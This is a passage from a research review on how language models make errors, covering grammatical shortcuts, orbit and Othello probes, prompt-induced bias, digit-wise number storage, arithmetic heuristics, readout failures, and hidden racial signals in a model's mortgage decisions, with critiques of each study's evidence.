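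The groups were far from distinct, however. On a measure where 1 means perfect separation, grouping the models by base scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028, and at random 0.014. The base explained the pattern better than the instructions did but left most of the variation unexplained.

T5 and OLMo differ in design and size as well as training text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the text. Doing so would require pre-training one design on two different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues could not afford. To save money, they also trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, which may have limited how far new instructions could change it. This probably doesn't explain the result, because versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained in full showed the same pattern.

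### Grammatical errors that form early and stay

Some ordinary mistakes also appear early in pre-training and never go away. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words, an amount closer to what a child hears than to what a commercial model is trained on. At intervals they tested it on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, and recorded which sentence in each pair the model assigned the higher probability.

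For 34 kinds of contrast, the model's preference was right both early and late in training. For nine, it was wrong early and right later. For the other 24, it was wrong in both periods, although one of these had become right by the very end. No preference went from right to wrong. Most of this split between right and wrong seems to have emerged by about step 7,000 of 30,800.

Manna and colleagues suspect that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, and that misleading word pairs make it prefer the wrong sentences at first. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, because it never says whom he will talk to. Yet in a large collection of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating". A model that looked only at neighbouring words would therefore choose the wrong sentence. To choose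 correctly, it has to connect "irritating" with the missing object of "talk to".

The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, these errors come from a shortcut that a model learned early and kept using. But the evidence for it is thin so far. The researchers judged by eye whether word pairs would favour the right or wrong sentence, and they already knew how the model had behaved. They considered only 14 of the 24 persistent errors to be fair tests, and word pairs predicted 12 of those 14. Five of the other ten came from badly matched sentences. In one of those pairs, the model is supposed to prefer "Robert has saluted" to "Robert has gone to", but "gone to" is a very common phrase.

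Manna and colleagues also observed the model's training without changing it. If early word pairs cause the model to get stuck, then adding more sentences like the one about Patrick in the first few thousand steps should prevent the error, and adding the same sentences later should help less. The model recovered on nine contrasts, so early errors aren't always permanent. GPT-2, which had far more training, did much better overall on the same sentences, so some of these errors may just come from too little text.

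### Accurate predictions without the right rule

A model can also predict very well without learning the rule behind what it predicts. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's law.

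They call their method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to choose one rule over others that fit the same data, and is unrelated to prejudice. The probes described earlier read activations, but this one tests how a model learns. The researchers train the model a little further on a small new task and see how it generalizes from the few examples to new cases. If the model has learned Newton's laws, its predictions for the new cases should fit those laws.

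Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million adjustable numbers on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. With more data, they used software to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Newton's law is

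F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the software instead found

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

The search found a different formula for each of five samples, all of them nonsense. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

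That comparison model had an advantage. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the original model could predict orbits very well without working out the mass, which it then needed for the force. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the model could work out from the positions it was given. The model also may not have applied five different laws. The cosine of a cosine only varies between about 0.54 and 1, so a formula like the one above is nearly constant, and the software may have been fitting noise.

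Vafa and colleagues found a clearer pattern in models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. About 90% of these models' first-choice moves were legal. The researchers gave the models many small made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. A model that uses the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position, and usually different answers for games that lead to different positions. In all five designs tested, models that had learned Othello were worse at telling positions apart than untrained models of the same design.

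The models seem to have grouped positions that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers asked one to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the right set of legal moves. A model needs only that set to predict the next move, so its training did little to make it keep other details of the board. This is good evidence that the models learned structure, though not the structure a person would expect. It doesn't prove that the models' activations lack the full board, since a model might encode the board and not use it for a new task.

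Researchers could use a version of this test to study social bias. They could teach a model that a few invented people, all nurses with women's names, are good at a made-up game, then check whether it predicts that other nurses or other women are good at it too. The result would show which category the model uses when it generalizes. Because the people and the game are invented, the model could not have copied the answer from a web page.

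### Copying what the prompt reports

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it tests how the model uses new information. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment they told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a preference for Tenits. In another they told them that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people prefer more money. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either.

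The models favoured the currency people had chosen about as strongly in the second experiment as in the first. In every run, GPT-4o's replies stated that people preferred that currency. The tendency weakened when following it would cost money, but it didn't disappear.

Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, and in strict logic it is. But the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", and in all its examples people chose the same currency. A human reader might well conclude that people like Tenits, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention the choices. The study had no human participants for comparison, so some of the effect could be a measurement artefact.

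Other experiments measured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The researchers offered the models coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose some other amount. If a model accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused one of $5, they estimated its loss aversion as the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. A value of 1 would mean that the model weighed losses and gains equally.

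Without added information, GPT-4o scored 1.09. After it read the abstract of a paper that reports strong loss aversion in people, it scored 1.79, even though the paper describes loss aversion as a bias. After it read an abstract that reports almost none, from a paper Yechiam co-wrote, it scored 1.04. The abstracts affected Qwen much less, with scores of 1.17 and 1.05. When the prompt instead described a made-up experiment, both models copied its participants to about the same degree whether there were 43 or 10,583.

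Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers on bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. But their prompt instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, and the only information it gave them was a paper's abstract. A model that behaved as the paper's findings describe may just have been following instructions. Leaving out that instruction, or asking the model to decide as a rational investor would, could help distinguish following instructions from copying a bias.

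The model was the same in both cases, so the difference between 1.09 and 1.79 came from the prompt. Training can't have taught GPT-4o a preference for Tenits either. It did give the model a tendency to follow reported behaviour, which is more general than any one bias and could produce many. The experiments don't show that GPT-4o acquired its existing biases in the same way. To test that, researchers would have to train a model on papers about loss aversion and then offer it the coin tosses without any paper in the prompt.

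Copying from the prompt could still do harm on its own. An employer might give a chatbot a summary of past hires, most of them men, and ask it to rank new applicants. If the model treats the employer's past choices as a preference to follow, it could favour men regardless of what its training had taught it about men and women.

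## Looking inside the model at arithmetic and judgement errors

Retraining a model or rewording its prompt can show what causes a mistake, but not which internal steps produce it. To find those steps, researchers can use the pattern of mistakes to guess how the model represents something, then check that guess against the model's activations. Arithmetic suits this approach because every problem has one right answer, and different ways of storing a number lead to different errors.

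### Wrong by a digit

The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report that when a language model gets such a sum wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

A model that stored each number as a single magnitude, like the height of mercury in a thermometer, should usually miss by a little. As an invented example, suppose the correct answer is 833 and the model's answers form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5. Only about 2% of its wrong answers would miss by an exact multiple of 10, and it would practically never answer 633. If the model instead stored three separate digits and got each one wrong 5% of the time, about 65% of its wrong answers would miss by an exact multiple of 10, and 95% would have just one wrong digit.

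Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. Llama 3 reads and writes every number from 0 to 999 as one token, so it can't have made these errors by writing digits one at a time and getting one wrong.

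In another test, Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. A model that compared magnitudes should do much better on 121 and 921 than on 121 and 122. But Llama 3 8B was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

These errors fit digit-by-digit storage but don't prove it, because the pattern could also come from the method of adding. People who add in columns on paper make mistakes in single digits too, however they think of numbers. To separate storage from method, Levy and Geva looked at the activations for a number on its own.

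### Reading and changing the digits

They trained probes that place each digit d on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)).

The probes read each digit as a position on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours, where 9 is next to 0. On numbers they had not seen in training, they read every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%. A probe that put the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

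That last comparison is harsher than it looks, because neighbouring positions are 36 degrees apart on the ten-digit circle but only 0.18 degrees apart on the other circle. A probe could locate a number's size quite well and still almost never get it exactly right. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, a 2024 paper that argues for a magnitude code, also found that its probes could not recover the exact number. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) later read the logarithm of a number's size from Mistral 7B with a typical error of about 2.3% on simple prompts. For 833, that is an error of about 19, which is small enough to distinguish it from 633 but too large to distinguish it from 823. Models may well store both a rough size and a set of digits.

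Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digits. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with the same number, and moved one digit's representation to the opposite side of the circle. This should change the digit by five, turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A similar edit based on magnitude worked less than 1% of the time, and a random replacement would work about 0.1% of the time.

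So the digit code does affect the answer, but an edit that fails at least 85% of the time can't have changed everything the model uses. Levy and Geva accept that the model may also represent the number in other ways, or may have passed some information on before the layer they edited. They suggest that a model might favour digits because small errors are less likely to change them. A 1% error would turn a magnitude of 120 into about 121, but would be too small to turn one digit into another.

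### A bag of heuristics

How a model stores numbers doesn't determine how it combines them. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews the evidence and explains that researchers disagree about whether models follow an algorithm or match patterns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue for something in between, which they call a bag of heuristics. They studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older open models, Pythia and GPT-J.

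A neuron is a single number among a language model's activations. One neuron in Llama 3 8B has a high value for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as whether a number is even, or to the range of one of the numbers in the problem. Together, these neurons can make 158 the most probable answer to 226 − 68, though none of them computes it alone.

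In this simplified version, three neurons each add one point to the answers they promote. The last two neurons and all the points are invented.

| Candidate answer | Favours 150–180 | Favours 140–160 | Favours a final 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the third neuron adds only 0.1, the lead of 158 over 155 shrinks to 0.1, and a small contribution from elsewhere in the model could reverse it. If the second neuron is weak instead, the next most likely answer is 168, and the model may be off by exactly ten. A bag of heuristics could therefore produce some of the same errors as digit-by-digit storage, which is another reason not to infer how the model stores numbers from its errors alone.

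For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues picked the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable heuristic. To test whether the heuristics mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it generally fell less on problems that didn't fit. In another test, switching off neurons whose heuristics applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply.

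Nikankin and colleagues used the same approach to test two explanations of the model's mistakes. A problem might have too few applicable heuristics, or those heuristics might promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's score was slightly lower on those problems, so the researchers conclude that weak promotion is the main cause.

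The evidence that the heuristics aren't missing is better than the evidence that they promote the correct answer too weakly. The difference in promotion was slight, and nearly any theory would predict it, because a model that answers wrongly has given some other answer a higher score. Measuring how much the same neurons promoted the model's wrong answer would be more informative. If neurons that favour a final 8 were weak whenever the model got the last digit wrong, the heuristics would explain which mistakes the model makes as well as why it makes mistakes at all.

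The heuristics seem to be more than memorized strings of symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in three Llama models the neurons' heuristics stay largely the same whether a problem is written in symbols, words or computer code, although the agreement is lower for division. The three forms share few tokens, so copying answers from web pages would not easily produce this result. The heuristics are therefore a fairly clear case of learned structure, though messier than the method children learn at school.

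### Errors at the carry

Longer problems produce a different pattern. In 47 + 35, the units add up to 12, so a one carries over and the tens become 8. A model that answers 72 has apparently lost the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers a model's internal carry from its mistakes in this way. A digit one too low implies a missing carry, and a digit one too high implies an extra one. This inference assumes that the model added the digits in the column correctly, so it needs support from probes, which the study also trains.

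*AI-rithmetic* (2026) proposes that some models slip independently at each position where the decision to carry is close. If the chance of a slip is p and a problem has n such positions, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 74% when p is 2% and n is 15. This formula often matches the observed errors, though several language models slipped less often at the last of these positions. It does not describe what happens inside the models.

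In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small models from Alibaba's Qwen series got a digit wrong in the lower columns, the wrong digit usually matched the correct one in being even or odd. In the higher columns, more of their errors were off by one, as after a wrong carry. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the models track whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself.

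That guess is reasonable, but the mistakes alone can't confirm it. Products of random whole numbers are even three-quarters of the time. A program that ignored the problem and guessed "even" or "odd" in those proportions would be right about whether the last digit is odd or even 62.5% of the time, so a test needs a baseline above one half. An intervention would be more convincing. If researchers could change the odd-or-even signal in the activations and the answer moved from 6 to 7 or 5, but not to 8, the model would have to be using that signal.

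### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

The correct way to compare two lengths is to put them in the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models do this. They express the correct rule as

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10 and measuring units in metres, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The second length is larger, but only just.

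Seven open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 series did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was near zero. A noisy version of the correct rule could produce this pattern, but a model might instead combine two crude cues, one favouring the larger number and one favouring the larger unit. In this example, the first cue favours 110 cm and the second favours 1.2 m.

To compare the explanations, Sasaki and colleagues used simple linear formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. The table shows the share of the variation in this preference that each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. The last column covers only close comparisons, in which the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

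| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin from the correct rule | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The correct rule is at some disadvantage in close comparisons, because all the margins are near zero and leave the formula little to predict from. But that can't explain why two crude cues did so well. When two lengths are nearly equal, the one with the larger number must have the smaller unit (unless both have the same unit), and the model's preference depended mostly on which side had the larger number and smaller unit.

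Sasaki and colleagues next looked for parts of the activations that corresponded to the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. They copied these parts from other comparisons and checked whether the answer changed as expected. This worked better than copying parts that corresponded to the two lengths on a common scale, in every layer they reported. However, the two differences add up exactly to the margin, so the expected answer after each change was the one the correct rule would give. The experiment is good evidence that the models compare numbers and units separately. The evidence that they do so crudely comes from the linear formulas, and Sasaki and colleagues say they have not ruled out other explanations. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, which could write out the conversion.

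### Right answers inside wrong ones

In each case, the researchers traced the mistake to how the model stores or combines numbers. A model may also have the right information but answer wrongly because of an error in the readout, the later steps that turn a representation into an answer.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Google's small Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471. They trained probes on the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it answered, to predict the first digit of its answer and, separately, the first digit of the correct sum. The best probes were more than 90% accurate on both. The model answered half of the problems wrongly, so even if all of a probe's errors fell on those problems, it found the correct digit for at least 80% of them.

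A probe could have achieved this by reading the two numbers from the activations and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer and found that they could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum became accurate only in deep layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have worked in the early layer too, where both numbers were already available. The researchers still conclude only that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes learn to clean up.

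By combining the two kinds of probe, they could predict with more than 90% accuracy whether the model was about to make a mistake (guessing would give 50%). Without further training, their detectors still reached about 85% on the steps of word problems. But the model evidently had difficulty using this information. When they told it that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation, it corrected at most 11.8% of its errors, or 21 out of 178.

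Yuchi and colleagues found an even larger gap with questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Probes on seven small open models picked the larger number 94% to 99% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose whichever number came second, so their answers aren't evidence of how they compare numbers. The problem is smaller in better models. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, got 94% right.

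Ordinary further training on such questions raised the small models' average from 57% to 92%. Adding a training term that rewarded a clearer internal comparison raised it to 95%. Yuchi and colleagues noticed that models answered better when probes worked relatively well in the first three layers. They speculate that in the other models the comparison forms too late for the remaining layers to use it.

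Questions that take two steps give more direct evidence of such delays. To answer where the author of *Emma* was born, for example, the model has to identify Jane Austen before it can look up her birthplace. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, reports that Biran and colleagues found many failures happened because the model completed the first step too late. They corrected some of these failures by back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one to give the model more layers in which to finish. This is good evidence of a readout error, because back-patching supplies no new information. Other studies in the survey found models that completed the first step and then failed to use the result.

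### Post-training can spoil a judgement or repair it

If answers depend on the readout, post-training could change them without changing what a model represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text was the work of a person or an AI. The study measures performance with

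d′ = √2 × z(AUC),

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human one, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means no ability, and a negative value means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't make d′ negative, because it lowers the scores of all texts alike.

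Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a typical d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ for the models' answers was mostly near zero, and sometimes clearly below it. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chat messages, meaning it gave the AI message the higher score in only about 28% of pairs. On average, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34, though the drop varied a lot with the model and prompt wording.

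A simple classifier that counted words did at least as well as the probes on the chat messages, with a d′ of 1.73, so the probes' success doesn't mean that these models have a concept of AI writing. The probes may have read much the same information about word choice, which any model has to take in when it reads a text, and the model may have no mechanism that connects that information with the question.

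Laubrock then tested whether training could create such a connection by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of German news texts. The model's d′ rose to 4.28 on new news texts and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. A probe could still separate the chat messages about as well as before. The model's answers on them closely followed the scores of another probe, trained on news in the original base model, which also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. The model had learned a shortcut that failed on the chat messages because the features that mark AI news articles tend to mark human chat messages.

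Post-training had the opposite effect on a task with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. In the table, 4.54 is the highest possible d′.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
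| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of Gemma 3 rarely output "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. In Apertus and OLMo 2, the probes were perfect but the answers were poor, which looks like a pure readout error that post-training repaired.

But a probe could score perfectly on this set even if the model ignored the word "not" completely. Every statement contains "not", so the probe only has to detect whether the city and country belong together and then reverse the answer. Another result in the study suggests that the base models came close to ignoring the word. When Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements and applied it to the negated ones, it labelled true statements false and false ones true in both Apertus and OLMo 2. After the first stage of post-training, the same kind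 of probe got them the right way round. So post-training probably changed how these models represent a negated statement by the time they answer, as well as how they use that representation.

Activation patching can locate the change more precisely. Laubrock copied activations from the post-trained models into the base models, either at the words of the statement or at the words after it, where the model prepares its answer. In Apertus, the activations at the statement never reproduced more than 23% of the improvement, while those after it reproduced 96% by layer 10 of 32. In OLMo 2, the activations at the statement alone reproduced 82% of the improvement at layer 12, even though every later layer belonged to the base model. The base version of OLMo 2 could therefore use a better representation of a negated statement quite well when given one, so much of its original error lay in the representation.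 In Apertus, most of the improvement came from the steps between the statement and the answer.

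## Looking inside the model at social bias

A model that adds 132 and 238 has to hold some information about those numbers, so researchers who study arithmetic know roughly what to look for. It is less obvious what a stereotype would look like inside a model. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that a system can be biased without containing any state that stands for a claim such as "old people are bad with computers".

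### A bias that is stored nowhere

Johnson imagines a program that keeps a list of people, each with an age and a label of good or bad with computers. To classify someone new, the program finds the five people on the list who are closest in age and uses their most common label. If four of the five people closest to a 72-year-old are labeled bad with computers, the 72-year-old gets that label too. The program only compares ages and counts labels, so the bias comes from who is on the list, not from a rule about old people in the code. Johnson calls this kind of bias truly implicit.

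Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives a functional account of social bias, which defines a bias by what it does. On this account, a social bias is whatever takes a system from a person's group to a stereotyped trait, much as a generalization about the group would. She thinks people can be biased in this way whether or not they believe the stereotype. Suppose two colleagues each rush to help Jan, who is elderly, join a video call. One believes that old people are bad with computers. The other sincerely believes that age makes no difference, but her mind compares Jan with older people she has met and reaches the same conclusion. Johnson compares the second colleague to a chess player who plans every move consciously but has never noticed a habit of bringing the queen out early.

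Johnson argues against representationalism, the view that having a bias means having a mental state, such as a belief or an association, whose content is the stereotype. If this view is right, a researcher who inspects a biased model should find a state that means something like "old people are bad with computers". The state should become active when the model judges an old person, and deleting it should end the bias.

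On Johnson's account, that is only one possibility. The researcher might instead find a state for age and a procedure for comparing cases, but no general link between old age and computers, so there would be no single item to delete. If someone removed one of the 72-year-old's four unskilled neighbours, the next-closest person would take that neighbour's place, and would probably be bad with computers too. Adding many older people who are good with computers would change the verdict without changing the code.

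A representationalist could reply that the list itself represents the stereotype, spread over many entries. That seems a stretch, because the program uses only five entries at a time. Language models also don't keep their training examples in a list, so the comparison with them is loose. Still, the example shows that failing to find a stereotype inside a model is not evidence that the model is unbiased. Johnson also expects the same bias to exist in several forms within one system, which researchers can test. If she is right, removing one form may leave the others working.

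### Equal approvals and unequal activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England looked for racial bias in a model's activations after finding none in its mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 matched pairs of invented applications, each with a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The applications in a pair differed only in the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, to answer "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

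The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, a difference of two applications. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. The model was about equally confident in its decisions for both groups. It approved applicants with better credit scores more often, so it was not answering at random.

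Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token before the answer. For each layer they computed

μ = average over all pairs of (activations with the Black-associated name − activations with the White-associated name).

The length of μ grew from about zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal, then suppresses it just before answering.

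Both parts of that conclusion are doubtful. At both layer 24, where the difference starts to grow, and layer 46, where it peaks, μ was about 1% of the size of the activations. So the racial difference seems to have grown between those layers mostly because all the activations did. Models of this kind also rescale their activations just before they choose a word, which might account for much of the drop at the end.

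A difference in activations alone is not a bias on either philosophical view. Two different names must produce different activations somewhere, and a model could represent that a name is more common among Black Americans without inferring anything about the applicant's credit. Thomas Kelly, whose rival account Johnson discusses, defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A model that approves both groups at the same rate hasn't obviously departed from one. To show a hidden bias, the researchers had to connect the difference in activations with the decision.

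### Pushing the model towards a denial

Tripathy and Buckmann tried to make this connection by steering. They added a multiple of μ to the model's activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + k × μ.

A positive k moves an application towards the average for Black-associated names, and a negative k moves it towards the average for White-associated names. The sizes of k ranged from 5 to 40, and the test set was a random sample of 100 pairs in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. At layers 18 to 24, a k of 40 turned almost all of the 32 approvals for applicants with White-associated names into denials. Steering the approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average had much less effect, and steering seldom turned a denial into an approval.

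The researchers interpret this asymmetry as a hidden bias in one direction. But any signal that favours denial would produce some of this asymmetry. If adding μ pushes the model towards denial, subtracting μ should push it towards approval, which can't turn approvals into denials. It should turn some denials into approvals, but this rarely happened. This might be because the model denied nearly three-quarters of all applications, many perhaps by a wide margin. If "approve" leads by 1 point on one application and trails by 5 on another, a push of 2 points can reverse only the first decision. Comparing how far the scores moved, instead of counting reversed decisions, would show whether the asymmetry is real.

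Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite asymmetry. It also approved both groups equally, but steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names. A stereotype both models had learned from the web should have produced the same asymmetry in both. In a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, steering disrupted the output so badly that "A" and "B" together received less than half the probability.

Steering in Gemma's late layers had little effect, even though μ was longest there. To test whether the late difference was noise, the researchers took μ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. At k = 10, it reversed all 32 approvals, more than layer 24's own μ did at that setting. They conclude that the late layers carry a strong racial signal that the model has learned not to use. But the μ from layer 46 is much longer than the μ from layer 24, so the same k changes the activations much more. A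 fair comparison would use vectors of equal length, including some in random directions.

### Is the difference about race?

The researchers also ran a placebo test, in which both names in a pair came from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals. They infer that μ reflects race and not just any difference between names.

The placebo test is a good idea, but it has two weaknesses. If the names in each pair were ordered at random, the differences between individual names would tend to cancel in the average, however the model represents race. A smaller μ also gives a smaller push at the same k, so the weaker steering may be due only to the length of μ.

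Nayeem and Rafiei found that White-associated names are also more often a single token than Black-associated names, so μ could include that difference as well as race. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) acknowledge a similar limit on their method for models of tabular data. They intervene on a whole layer to capture most of the information about a sensitive attribute, but the direction they find may also carry correlated or unrelated information.

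Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to look for a more specific sign of race. A model packs many pieces of information into the same activations, so a single neuron rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent those activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list, and to rebuild the activations from those features. Many of the features each respond to one recognizable thing.

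The researchers applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each to four of Gemma's layers. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two sets of names, after adjusting for the financial details. None of the top features was recognizably connected with race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

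This result only appears to match Johnson's prediction, because the researchers looked for a representation of race itself. She argues that a *stereotype* may not be represented, and on her account a truly biased model could still represent race. A search that tested her claim would look for something that connects race with credit.

Sparse autoencoders can find social categories under easier conditions. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, and tested it with 665 short prompts such as "The girl" and "His wife". Of the 523 features that responded selectively, 74 responded best to prompts about men. These prompts state a person's sex outright, whereas the mortgage applications gave only a name. The novels are also largely about marriage, family and class, so even a small model would likely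 learn those categories.

### Four claims about a feature

The mortgage study moves from "the activations differ by race" to "the difference can change decisions" to "the model has a hidden bias". Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, offer a way to check such steps. They separate four claims that researchers often run together:

- Association: the feature differs between two kinds of input.
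- Control: changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.
- Sufficiency: giving the feature a value that it takes on ordinary inputs is enough to produce the behaviour.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on the feature.

Steering can prove control but neither of the last two, because a large push can take a feature far outside its natural range, where it may trigger computations that ordinary text never does.

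Che and Li test sufficiency and use by exchanging values between matched inputs. One input in each pair normally shows the behaviour and the other normally doesn't. In installation, they copy the feature's value from the first input into the second. In removal, they copy it from the second into the first. They divide each effect by the natural difference in behaviour:

installation fraction = (rise in the behaviour after installation) / (natural difference)

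removal fraction = (fall in the behaviour after removal) / (natural difference).

Suppose a hypothetical model declines to answer 20% of questions about famous films and 60% of questions about obscure ones, a difference of 40 points. One feature is more active for obscure films. If installing its "obscure" value into questions about famous films raises the rate from 20% to 26%, the installation fraction is 6/40, or 0.15. If removing that value from questions about obscure films lowers the rate from 60% to 50%, the removal fraction is 10/40, or 0.25. A feature that fully explained the behaviour would score 1 on both.

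They applied these tests to a feature that Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found with a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The feature is more active for films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model doesn't know. Steering the model with this feature raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 33% to 79%, which looks like strong evidence that the model uses the feature to decide when to decline.

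The same feature had almost no effect at ordinary values. On 400 new questions, Che and Li set it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, and the model declined 38.5% of the time instead of 37%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When they set it to 117.8, almost four times the highest value it reached naturally on those questions, the rate rose to 49%.

The exchange tests gave very different results for different features:

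| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for matching verbs to subjects | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
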